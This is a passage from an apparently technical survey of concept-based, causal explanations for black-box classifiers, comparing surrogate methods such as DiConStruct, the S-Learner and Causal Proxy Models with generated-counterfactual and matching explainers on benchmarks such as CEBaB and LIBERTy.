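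The effect also depends on g. To remove a suspicious device from a payment, the merchant could fill in the data of one popular phone or of a random device from an ordinary payment. The black box may respond differently to the two, so the merchant has to report which replacement it used.

Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. Each bar was red or green, and they varied how reliably colour indicated the class. Because they drew the pictures themselves, they could recolour each bar and run the network again to measure the true effect of colour.

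In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network still learned to ignore colour, so colour's true effect was zero. However, TCAV, a popular method that looks for a concept's direction inside a network, gave colour its maximum score of 1.0.

For images that nobody can simply redraw, they trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to generate images. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns such a list, together with a class label and a concept value, back into an image. They used it in two ways:

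- **New images.** Draw a random list of numbers, decode it once as red and once as green, and run the classifier on both images. The average difference is the estimated effect.
- **Edited images.** Encode a real image, decode it with the opposite colour, and compare the classifier's outputs for the original and the edited version. This also gives an effect for each image.

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | New images | Edited images | Difference in average score |
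|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The last column compares the classifier's scores for red and green bars without altering any image. This comparison exaggerates the effect of color every time because it also includes the effect of the bar's orientation. A surrogate trained only on the scores of unaltered inputs has to learn from associations like these.

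The estimates from new images are close to the truth, but those from edited images are far too low whenever colour matters. The encoded numbers may have kept some of the original colour, so that the decoder changed it only partly. These low estimates are a serious problem for an analyst, who wants to know about a particular payment rather than payments in general. The editing method did much better on coloured handwritten digits, where its average estimates were within 0.005 of the true effect.

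A generator can also pick up the associations that the method is meant to remove. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, it may add a car when used to add a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Using the class label itself as the concept should give a large effect, and they measured 0.152 on the digits, where the maximum is 0.2. A random concept unrelated to the image should have no effect, and they measured 0.003. They stress that a generator can pass both checks and still give wrong estimates.

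Newer explainers also change the input and rerun the model. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) uses a generator to estimate the effect defined by Goyal and colleagues. The generator is trained without the detector it helps to explain, so researchers can use the same interventions to compare several independently trained detectors.

In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) break a time series into learned patterns, edit a pattern, decode the result into a new series and run the black box on it. They prove that this method ranks the effects of different edits correctly if the errors on the edited series are small enough. Suppose two edits have true effects of 0.30 and 0.20. If the scores for each set of edited series are off by less than 0.05 on average, the ranking is right because the two errors together are smaller than the 0.10 difference between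 the effects.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee that changing a concept in the surrogate shows what the black box would do, because fidelity measures errors only on unaltered inputs. The surrogate that relied on A had an average error of 0.04, but it ranked two concepts with true effects of 0 and 0.8 in the wrong order.

### Letting the other concepts respond

If a concept affects others, changing it in the world would change them too. The framework of Bjøru and colleagues, published in December 2025, takes this into account. It has three parts:

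1. A structural causal model of the concepts determines which of them change after an intervention, and with what probability.
2. A mapping turns the new concept values into a new input. It also receives everything about the original input that the concepts don't cover, such as the background of a photograph.
3. The black box classifies the new input.

Their main measure is the probability of sufficiency. For a case that lacks a concept and has a certain label, it is the probability that adding the concept would change the label. (The same calculation works for removing a concept.) For a single case,

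probability of sufficiency = sum over possible responses of the other concepts: probability of the response × (1 if the black box changes its label, 0 if not)

The classifier had labelled the woman mentioned earlier as young. In the causal model, age affects gray hair and glasses, so there are four possible pictures of her as an old woman. The classifier still labelled her young in the picture with neither gray hair nor glasses, and old in the other three. The probability that it would have labelled her old if she had been old is therefore the probability that being old would have given her gray hair, glasses or both, which was 0.121. A model that treated the concepts as independent would not give her gray hair or glasses when it changed her age, so it would put this probability at 0.

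The probability of gray hair comes from a noise term that picks one of 16 rules for how hair colour depends on age and gender. Bjøru and colleagues allowed five of them:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| Never gray | 77.4% |
| Gray only in old men | 15.1% |
| Gray in all old people | 7.1% |
| Gray in all men and in old women | 0.3% |
| Always gray | 0.1% |

The woman is young and doesn't have gray hair, which rules out "always gray". Two of the remaining rules would make her gray in old age, with a combined probability of 0.074. Glasses account for the rest of the 0.121. These probabilities reflect a dataset of celebrity photographs, where old women with gray hair are rare.

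Being old would have changed the label for 97.2% of those labelled young. Gray hair had an average effect of 31.8%, but the effect was much larger for men (58.0%) than for women (18.1%).

The measure counts only changes of label. If changing the device lowered a fraud score from 0.95 to 0.55 with a cut-off of 0.5, the probability of sufficiency would be zero, although an analyst would want to know about the drop. The framework could report the change in score instead, since it runs the black box on every altered input.

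Bjøru and colleagues are frank about what the method assumes:

- **The listed concepts are independent of everything else in the image.** The dataset has 40 attributes, and each explanation used only a few. The image generator also received the whole original photograph, including its old concept values, which breaks this assumption outright.
- **The list includes the concepts that matter to the classifier.** Bjøru and colleagues advise against choosing only those that ought to matter, since that could hide unwanted behaviour.
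- **The causal model is right.** A language model helped to choose the directions of the arrows, and one arrow runs from gender to smiling.
- **The generator changes only what it should.** It knows just two ages, young and old, so a person near the border may come out looking younger even when the age setting stays the same. If the label then changes, the explanation may credit another concept.

The generator was checked mainly by looking at its pictures. The structural equations are another weak point. In unusual cases, which are often the ones that need explaining, one causal model can give a counterfactual a probability of 0 while another that fits the data equally well gives it a probability of 1.

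Bjøru and colleagues also give a good reason to prefer total effects, which is that they don't change when other concepts are added to the list. If "young" is the only concept listed, its whole effect on the label is direct. Once gray hair and glasses are added, part of the effect passes through them, so the direct effect shrinks. If the list included every visible sign of age, the direct effect would be zero. DiConStruct appears to hold the other concepts fixed, so adding a seventh fraud concept could shorten the bar for "suspicious device" even though the black box had not changed.

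Bjøru and colleagues' method needs a causal model, a generator and many runs of the black box, whereas DiConStruct needs a single pass through the surrogate. But the errors in their method come from the causal model and the altered inputs, because it observes the black box's response to each input directly.

### When the weights depend on the score

The local version of DiConStruct also breaks the rule that each equation uses only a variable's parents and its own noise term, because its arrow weights depend on all the noise terms and often on the black box's actual score.

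This rule makes an intervention work. If the noise term for the device can affect the score only through the device concept, setting the concept by hand stops the noise term from affecting the score. In the local version, the noise term also influences the weights, so setting the device to "absent" replaces the concept's value, but the weights still come from a payment with a suspicious device.

The black box's score causes the same problem on a larger scale. It depends on the entire payment and influences every concept that has a parent, so it acts as a common cause that the graph doesn't show. The independence penalty can't remove it, because the score isn't a noise term.

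A surrogate with one concept shows what can happen to a counterfactual. Let the bias be −2 and the weight of the arrow from the device (D) to the score be

W = ( logit of the black-box score + 2 ) / ( logit of D )

The surrogate's logit is −2 + W × (logit of D), which always equals the logit of the black-box score. Its fidelity is therefore 100% on every payment where D's logit isn't 0.

Suppose the analyst's payment has a black-box score of 0.8 and a logit of 1 for D. If the merchant replaced the device data with those of an ordinary device, D's logit would fall to −2 and the black-box score would fall to 0.7.

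| | Black-box score used | Logit of D | Weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payment | 0.8 | 1 | 3.39 | 0.8 |
| Counterfactual in the surrogate | 0.8 | −2 | 3.39 | 0.0002 |
| Altered payment | 0.7 | −2 | −1.42 | 0.7 |

The same surrogate gives two estimates of how much the score would change with an ordinary device. The counterfactual predicts a fall of 0.8, while running the surrogate on the altered payment gives a fall of only 0.1, which is correct. To update the weight, the counterfactual would need the black box's score for the altered payment, which is the score it is meant to predict.

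Although this weight function is an extreme case, and nothing in the paper shows that the trained surrogates behave like it, it would still achieve a perfect distillation loss.

The best defence of the local version is that it summarises one decision. For a single payment, the noise terms and the black-box score are constants, so the weights are too. This gives an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions are well defined. Moreira and colleagues describe a separate causal model for each instance. LIME also fits a new linear model to every case, and its users don't expect the coefficients to hold for other cases.

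That defence justifies the arithmetic, but LIME fits its coefficients to the black box's scores for many altered versions of a case, so they contain some information about how the score changes near that case. Local DiConStruct has only one score for each payment, which isn't enough to determine how the black box would respond to a change. In the earlier example, three different pairs of weights reproduced a score of 0.8 exactly but implied completely different effects for the device.

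Local surrogates must also fit other payments, which restricts their weights. This is a reasonably strong defence of those that don't receive the black-box score. Surrogates that do receive it have much less need to learn how the concepts relate to the score. Their attributions summarise one of many models that agree with the black box on this payment. They don't show what the black box would have predicted, which is the question Moreira and colleagues pose.

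### Classifiers that compute through a concept graph

One way to close the gap between the explanation and the classifier is to use the causal model itself as the classifier. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) built such a classifier in *Causal Concept Graph Models*. A neural network first turns the input into hidden factors, one for each concept and one for the label. From these, the model provisionally estimates every variable. It then predicts each variable from its hidden factor and the provisional estimates of its parents in the graph.

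Setting a concept in such a model intervenes directly on the classifier that makes the decision, so there is no second model that might behave differently. An explanation that traces a prediction back through the graph is true of the classifier by construction.

The causal structure a model uses need not match the world's. Dominici and colleagues give the example of a model that infers smoking from lung cancer, although smoking is the cause, and then predicts a heart attack from smoking. The model may still predict well, and a user can correctly work out how it would respond if someone changed the value for lung cancer.

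De Felice and colleagues want the graph to match the world as well. Their causally reliable models combine a discovery algorithm with a language model that retrieves background knowledge and sets the direction of uncertain arrows. They criticise DiConStruct because it may not match the original classifier and because it learns its graph from observational data alone. The second criticism is true of the published experiments, but the method also accepts graphs drawn by experts.

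For one of their tests, they invented a hiring rule for photographs of faces in which attractiveness affected the decision only through a biased "qualified" label. They then fixed "qualified" inside each model and measured how much attractiveness still affected the decision. In their own model, the effect was exactly 0, as it had to be, because the built-in graph contained no other path from attractiveness to the decision. In a standard CBM with a linear second stage, it was 21.9%, because every concept is connected directly to the decision.

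But setting a concept inside the classifier differs from changing the input. In another test, De Felice and colleagues trained models to tell odd digits from even ones, using images in which all the odd digits were green. The language model correctly removed the arrow from colour to parity, so setting the colour concept had no effect on the answer. But when they reversed the colours in the test images, their model failed along with all the others. The network that reads the image had learned to associate green with odd digits, and the graph does not constrain that network.

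A person could repair much of the damage by entering the correct digit, which raised accuracy to about 90%. But a missing arrow from "suspicious device" to the score doesn't guarantee that the device data have no influence. To check, a merchant still has to alter a payment and run the classifier again.

Switching to such a classifier would also mean giving up LightGBM. De Felice and colleagues found that their models were about as accurate as ordinary neural networks on most of their datasets, but didn't compare them with tree-based models.

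Claims about the world remain as uncertain as the graph. On synthetic data, where the true graph is known, De Felice and colleagues counted the wrong arrows before and after the language model's corrections:

| Dataset | Arrows in the true graph | Errors, discovery algorithm | Errors, with language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins) | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 19 | 18 |
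| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (weather) | 66 | 22 | 22 |

The language model helped a great deal with the protein network and hardly at all with the insurance and weather networks. These are well-known test networks, so the correct graphs may have been in its training data. That data would not include a graph of a retailer's private fraud concepts.

Even a correct graph would not determine the equations. De Felice and colleagues claim only to approximate the results of interventions, not to find the true equations, and they leave counterfactual questions, such as the analyst's, to future work.

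## How accurate are distilled explainers when concept effects can be tested?

Text is easier to alter than a payment or a photograph. For example, a person can rewrite a restaurant review to make a rude waiter friendly without changing anything else. The difference between the black box's outputs on the two versions is the true effect of that change, and an explainer has to predict it from the original review alone. Since 2022, researchers have tested several explainers this way, including two kinds that work by distillation.

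### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable, which produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Each edit had to change one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means the review no longer gives an opinion on it. Five crowdworkers then labelled every text for the four concepts and gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited concept was the intended one.

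In the paper's simplified example, a four-star review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. Making the waiter friendly raises the rating to five stars, and making the lobster terrible lowers it to two.

The edits show how a concept affects people's ratings as well as a classifier's. Changing the service from negative to positive raised the crowdworkers' ratings by 0.98 stars on average, and raised the ratings predicted by Abraham and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT by 1.42 stars. For food the two effects were close, at 1.84 and 1.90. An explainer that perfectly described how people rate restaurants would therefore understate the effect of service on BERT's predictions.

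The edited reviews are only approximate counterfactuals, because the crowdworker has to guess what the same diner would have written after better service.

### The causal error

BERT gives each review five probabilities, one for each star rating. The effect of an edit is therefore a list of five changes, and the explainer predicts another such list. The causal error is the distance between the two lists, averaged over all pairs of original and edited reviews:

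causal error = average of distance( black box's actual change, explainer's predicted change )

This tests the causal concept effect one review at a time, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. Abraham and colleagues measure the distance in three ways:

- **L2 distance** is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It depends on both the direction and the size of the predicted change.
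- **Cosine distance** is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the lists, so it depends only on direction.
- **Norm difference** compares the lengths of the lists, so it depends only on size.

Suppose an edit moves a probability of 0.6 from four stars to two. Five explainers might make these predictions:

| Predicted change | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 moves from four stars to two | 0 | 0 | 0 |
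| 0.3 moves from four stars to two | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 moves from four stars to three | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 moves from two stars to four | 1.70 | 2.00 | 0 |
| No change | 0.85 | undefined | 0.85 |

The third explainer correctly predicts that the rating falls, but it has the same L2 distance as the explainer that predicts no change. All three distances treat the ratings as unordered categories, so when the correct rating is two stars, predicting three is scored no better than predicting five.

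### The S-Learner, a distilled CBM

One of the explainers that Abraham and colleagues tested was the S-Learner, which they adapted from a method for estimating the effects of treatments. It works as follows:

1. A fine-tuned language model predicts the value of each of the four concepts in the review.
2. A logistic regression turns those four values into five probabilities. It learns to do this from the black box's outputs on ordinary reviews.
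3. To predict the effect of better service, the S-Learner sets service to positive, runs the regression again and subtracts the earlier result.

This is a distilled CBM with its two stages trained separately. It is close to the global version of DiConStruct with the trivial graph, so its causal error is a useful guide to what such a surrogate might achieve on a similar task.

Most of the explainers in the study did no better than a simple matching baseline, which looks for a real review with the desired concept values and runs the black box on it. The S-Learner was one of the few that beat the baseline on any measure.

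### Training on edited inputs

The S-Learner is trained only on the black box's outputs for unedited reviews. Wu et al. (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained surrogates to imitate the black box on edited reviews as well. Each surrogate starts as a copy of the black box, including its weights, so the method needs more access than a black-box setting allows. The training loss includes an ordinary distillation term for the original reviews and a term for the edited ones, which comes in two variants.

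The first variant represents each possible change, such as "service becomes positive", with a token that the model reads like a word. Four concepts with three values each require twelve tokens. During training, the proxy reads the original review followed by a token and learns to predict the black box's output for the human-edited review. Once trained, it needs only a review and a token to predict the effect of a change.

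The second variant swaps hidden states, the numbers that a network passes from layer to layer. In BERT, Wu and colleagues reserved 192 numbers in the tenth of its twelve layers for each concept. For the review with the rude waiter, training works like this:

1. Run the proxy on the review up to the tenth layer.
2. Run it on any other review with positive service, and copy that review's 192 service numbers into the first run.
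3. Finish the first run and compare the result with the black box's output for the edited review, in which the waiter is friendly.

The proxy's only information about the change is in the copied numbers, so it can match the target only if they encode the aspects of service that affect the rating. An additional loss trains each block of numbers to predict its concept's label.

The table gives the errors for BERT. The proxies in the table learned from human edits, and one version of the S-Learner used the same edits as extra training data.

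| Explainer | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen review | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Matching baseline | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| S-Learner with human edits | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Proxy with added token | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Proxy with swapped hidden states | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The explainer in the first row serves as a baseline. It picks a training review at random, runs the black box on it, and subtracts the output for the original review. Measured by L2, the S-Learner's error is only 12% lower than this baseline's, while the proxies' error is 46% lower.

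The S-Learner even does worse than the random review on cosine distance. The true effect is the black box's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. The random explainer subtracts the same output for the original, so half of its calculation is always right. If BERT is sure that a review has four stars, both the true and the estimated effect will have a large negative number for four stars, whichever review is drawn. The S-Learner lacks this advantage because it subtracts its own estimate of the output for the original. The proxies also subtract the black box's actual output, which explains part of their good cosine distance.

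The human edits barely helped the S-Learner because it trains on each edit as a separate review, with no link to the original. It also represents each review by only four concepts with three possible values each, which allows 3⁴ = 81 combinations. It must therefore predict the same effect for two reviews with the same concept values, even if one describes a slightly slow waiter and the other an abusive one.

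Human edits are expensive, so Wu and colleagues also tried sampled counterfactuals. They paired each review with another real review that had a different label for one concept and the same labels for the rest. This gave 74,574 training pairs, compared with 19,684 from human edits. With these pairs, the added-token proxy had an L2 error of 0.63. The hidden-state proxy reached 0.61 when the review to copy from was chosen using predicted concept labels instead of human ones.

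Sampling gave a little over a third of the improvement that human edits did. A merchant could pair payments in the same way with almost no effort. But two payments with the same labels for the other five concepts may still differ in ways the concepts leave out, and the proxy would learn those differences as part of the concept's effect.

The proxies also rated reviews about as well as the models they explained. Wu and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each star rating and then averages over the ratings. For hidden-state proxies trained on human edits, the results were:

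| Explained model | Black box | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| LSTM (an older type of network) | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that a proxy could replace its black box and explain its own ratings. For RoBERTa, this reduced the hidden-state proxy's L2 error from 0.47 to 0.37. The remaining error can't come from a mismatch between two models, because there is only one. However, changing part of a network's hidden state is still not equivalent to changing its input text.

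*MCCE* (2024), a later explainer for text classifiers, still uses the S-Learner and the added-token proxy as baselines for the causal error.

### A perfect copy with the wrong effects

Besides having different training data from the S-Learner, the proxies are large language models that process the whole review, whereas the S-Learner's second stage takes four values as input. Wu and colleagues also ran tests that separate the effect of training from that of architecture.

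In one ablation, they removed the loss for edited reviews from the hidden-state proxy, and the L2 error for BERT rose from 0.45 to 0.79. The two remaining losses trained the proxy to match the black box's outputs on ordinary reviews and to predict concept labels from the reserved numbers. ConceptDistil and DiConStruct train on the same two tasks.

The proxy's macro-F1 also fell to 0.60 in that test, so it may have been a poor imitation of BERT. A second test avoids this problem. Wu and colleagues used the black box itself as the proxy, with no further training, so its fidelity on ordinary reviews was perfect by definition. When they swapped the same blocks of numbers, its L2 error was 0.80, nearly as high as for a randomly chosen review. The norm difference was 0.76, which suggests that the swaps hardly changed the output.

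The untrained copy is an extreme case because nothing had trained it to keep information about service in those particular numbers. The first test is closer to a real explainer, since its reserved numbers had learned to predict the concepts. But a proxy without a bottleneck can still store a concept in one part of the network and base its output on another part. A distilled CBM's bottleneck prevents this, but the S-Learner's error of 0.74 shows that the restriction helps only slightly. Wu and colleagues don't report the S-Learner's fidelity on unedited reviews, so some of its error may come from poor imitation of the classifier.

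These results are good evidence that a surrogate trained to match a black box's ordinary outputs, even with concept labels, doesn't learn how the black box responds when a concept changes. The earlier example of an invented surrogate with 96% fidelity showed that this failure was possible, and these results show it in trained models on real text.

### Letting a language model write the edit

An explainer can also work without a surrogate. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite each review and then ran the black box on the rewritten text. The L2 error for RoBERTa was 0.48, about the same as the hidden-state proxy's 0.47. For the LSTM it was 0.49, lower than the proxy's 0.54.

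Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. They asked ChatGPT to change one concept while keeping its confounders fixed (other concepts that could distort the comparison). They also fine-tuned T5, a much smaller language model, on human edits. They compared these methods with several kinds of matching, which is up to 1,000 times faster because it searches a set of existing reviews. The table shows errors averaged over five classifiers and all three distances. Each prediction uses either a single altered or matched review, or the average of ten.

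| Method | One review | Ten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| T5 fine-tuned on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with a causally trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with an encoder fine-tuned on ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Randomly chosen review | 0.66 | 0.54 |

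An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and matching picks the texts whose lists are most similar. The causally trained encoder learned from ChatGPT's edits to make each review's list more similar to those of its correct edits and less similar to those of edits that had changed the wrong concept. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the candidates, this encoder's error fell from 0.52 to 0.09. The encoder could find a good match when there was one, but the ordinary reviews usually didn't include one.

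Gat and colleagues also proposed a less demanding standard, order-faithfulness. An explainer is order-faithful if it ranks the effects of concept changes by their true size, even if all the sizes it predicts are wrong.

An explainer's ranking of concept effects is provably always correct if its altered texts give the same outputs on average as true interventions would. An explainer that uses only observed data has no such guarantee. For any process that generates the data, one can add a hidden common cause that reverses the order of two effects on some classifier but leaves the observed data unchanged. The explainer gives the same ranking before and after, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. A surrogate whose causal graph comes from a discovery algorithm uses only observed data, so it also lacks this guarantee.

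The first result is weaker than it sounds because ChatGPT's edits may not behave like true interventions. On restaurant reviews, they came close to human edits, which also only approximate true interventions.

### Texts from a known causal model

In *LIBERTy* (January 2026), Toker, Calderon and colleagues did not use a human editor. They wrote three structural causal models and had GPT-4o turn the resulting concept values into texts of 300 to 350 words. The three datasets are interviews with nurses, from which the classifier predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work; forum posts, from which it diagnoses a disease; and job applicants' personal statements, which it rates.

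GPT-4o also receives a persona and a template, which make the texts more varied and count as noise terms, like the random numbers in the equations. To create a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues apply Pearl's three-step procedure, then have GPT-4o rewrite the text with the new concept values and the same persona and template. GPT-4o runs without randomness, so only the new concept values can change the text.

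In the nurse data, for example, age has three levels (0 for 24–32, 1 for 34–44 and 2 for 46–55). So does experience (0 for 4–9 years, 1 for 10–19 and 2 for 20–25). The equation for experience is

experience = 0.8 × age + noise, rounded and kept between 0 and 2

A nurse at age level 0 with a noise term of 0.3 has an experience value of 0.3, which rounds to 0 (4–9 years). Setting her age to level 2 gives 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9, which rounds to 2 (20–25 years). The comparison therefore gives a total effect, since the older nurse in the counterfactual interview also has a much longer career, and her licence and seniority may have changed too.

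Toker and colleagues explained five classifiers. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. Of the eight explainers, one generates counterfactuals with Gemini 1.5 Pro, five use matching, and one, LEACE, erases a concept from a model's hidden states. The eighth, ConceptSHAP, explains only a classifier's general behaviour, so it is missing from the results for single texts.

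They report the causal error, averaged over the three distances, and a score for order-faithfulness. This score is the share of output classes for which the explainer correctly predicts which of two concept changes to the same text has the larger effect.

Suppose better education changes an applicant's probabilities of being rated weak, qualified and outstanding by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.2, and more volunteering changes them by −0.1, +0.15 and −0.05. Subtracting the volunteering effects from the education effects gives differences that are negative, negative and positive. If the explainer's predicted effects give differences that are negative, positive and positive, the explainer has the right sign for two of the three classes and scores 0.67.

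| Explainer | Causal error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease data, three classifiers) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

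Even the best method gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. Generated counterfactuals, which easily beat matching on restaurant reviews, do worse here than every kind of matching.

Their errors weren't all random, even though their order-faithfulness of 0.49 is close to chance. Llama scored only 0.10 on the disease data, far below chance, probably because the edits often left its output unchanged. Unchanged output means a predicted effect of zero, and predicting zero for two effects counts as wrong whenever the true effects differ.

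### Why generated counterfactuals lost their lead

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each benchmark defines the correct answer. For restaurant reviews, the reference is a small edit made by a person, and a language model asked to change what the review says about the service makes much the same edit. A low error therefore partly measures how well the model imitates human editors.

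Results from a second benchmark, which Gat and colleagues built from tweets, support this. GPT-4 edited the tweets to produce the reference answers, and editing again did better than matching. Counterfactuals written by ChatGPT had an average error of 0.39, against 0.59 for the best matching method.

In the newer datasets, the reference follows from equations that Gemini was not given. Asked to make the nurse older, Gemini might leave her with six years' experience or give her fifteen, but the equation requires 20 to 25. Matching has an advantage here because its candidates come from the same causal model, so a real interview with an older nurse is likely to mention a long career.

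Part of the gap may come from how the comparison was set up. GPT-4o wrote the references and all the candidates for matching, while Gemini wrote the edits, so a classifier that is sensitive to writing style would favour matching. Toker and colleagues also compared four prompts on the job applications and say they chose the best, but by their own figures it came third, with an error of 0.57 against 0.54 for the best. That difference is too small to explain the reversal. Generated counterfactuals still beat the best matching method in one case, GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants, with an error of 0.43 against 0.50.

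The winning method's average error also looks better because it includes the DeBERTa classifier. The method's encoder is itself a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the same task, so the two probably treat texts very similarly. The method's error was 0.16 for that classifier and 0.48 for GPT-4o. Without DeBERTa, its average over the other four classifiers rises to 0.39, which is still better than the next method's 0.46.

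It is harder to explain why this kind of matching did so badly on restaurant reviews, where an encoder fine-tuned on ratings was no better than choosing a review at random. Such an encoder may place reviews with the same rating close together, so the match for a four-star review is usually another four-star review and the predicted effect is near zero. But the same should happen in the data on nurses and job applicants. Until someone explains the difference, a merchant can't assume that the best explainer on one benchmark will be the best on fraud data.

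The two benchmarks also measure different effects. A small edit shows how the black box would respond if one concept changed and the rest of the text stayed the same, which is close to a direct effect. The newer datasets measure the total effect under a causal model that Toker and colleagues made up. They argue that this causal model doesn't need to be true of the world, because the black box's response to a given text is real either way. This is a good defence of using the datasets to compare explainers, but it doesn't show that the ranking would be the same for texts written by people. When annotators checked the job applications, they found only 84.7% of the concept values that the texts were supposed to contain. If a text leaves out the changed concept, the measured effect will be too small.

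### Where this leaves DiConStruct

None of the eight explainers that Toker and colleagues tested is a distilled surrogate. They did not test the S-Learner, the Causal Proxy Models or anything like DiConStruct, and Moreira and colleagues report no causal error for DiConStruct. The S-Learner's result on restaurant reviews is therefore indirect evidence about DiConStruct. It applies best to the global version and much less to the local version, whose weights can depend on the black box's score.

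In November 2026, Rountree and colleagues tried a simpler check on their own concept layer by adding a placebo concept. The share of the effect that came from active concepts fell to 51.3%, compared with 64% to 78% in several versions without the placebo. Concept accuracy stayed at about 93%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this drop.

Researchers could test DiConStruct on the datasets with known causal models by training it once with the true graph, once with a discovered graph and once with the trivial graph, then comparing the causal errors. Fidelity couldn't distinguish these graphs in the original experiments, but the causal error might. Researchers would also have to establish which effect DiConStruct reports. If it holds the other concepts fixed, it would predict the effect of making the nurse older without giving her a longer career, and it would be wrong about the total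 effect even with the correct graph.
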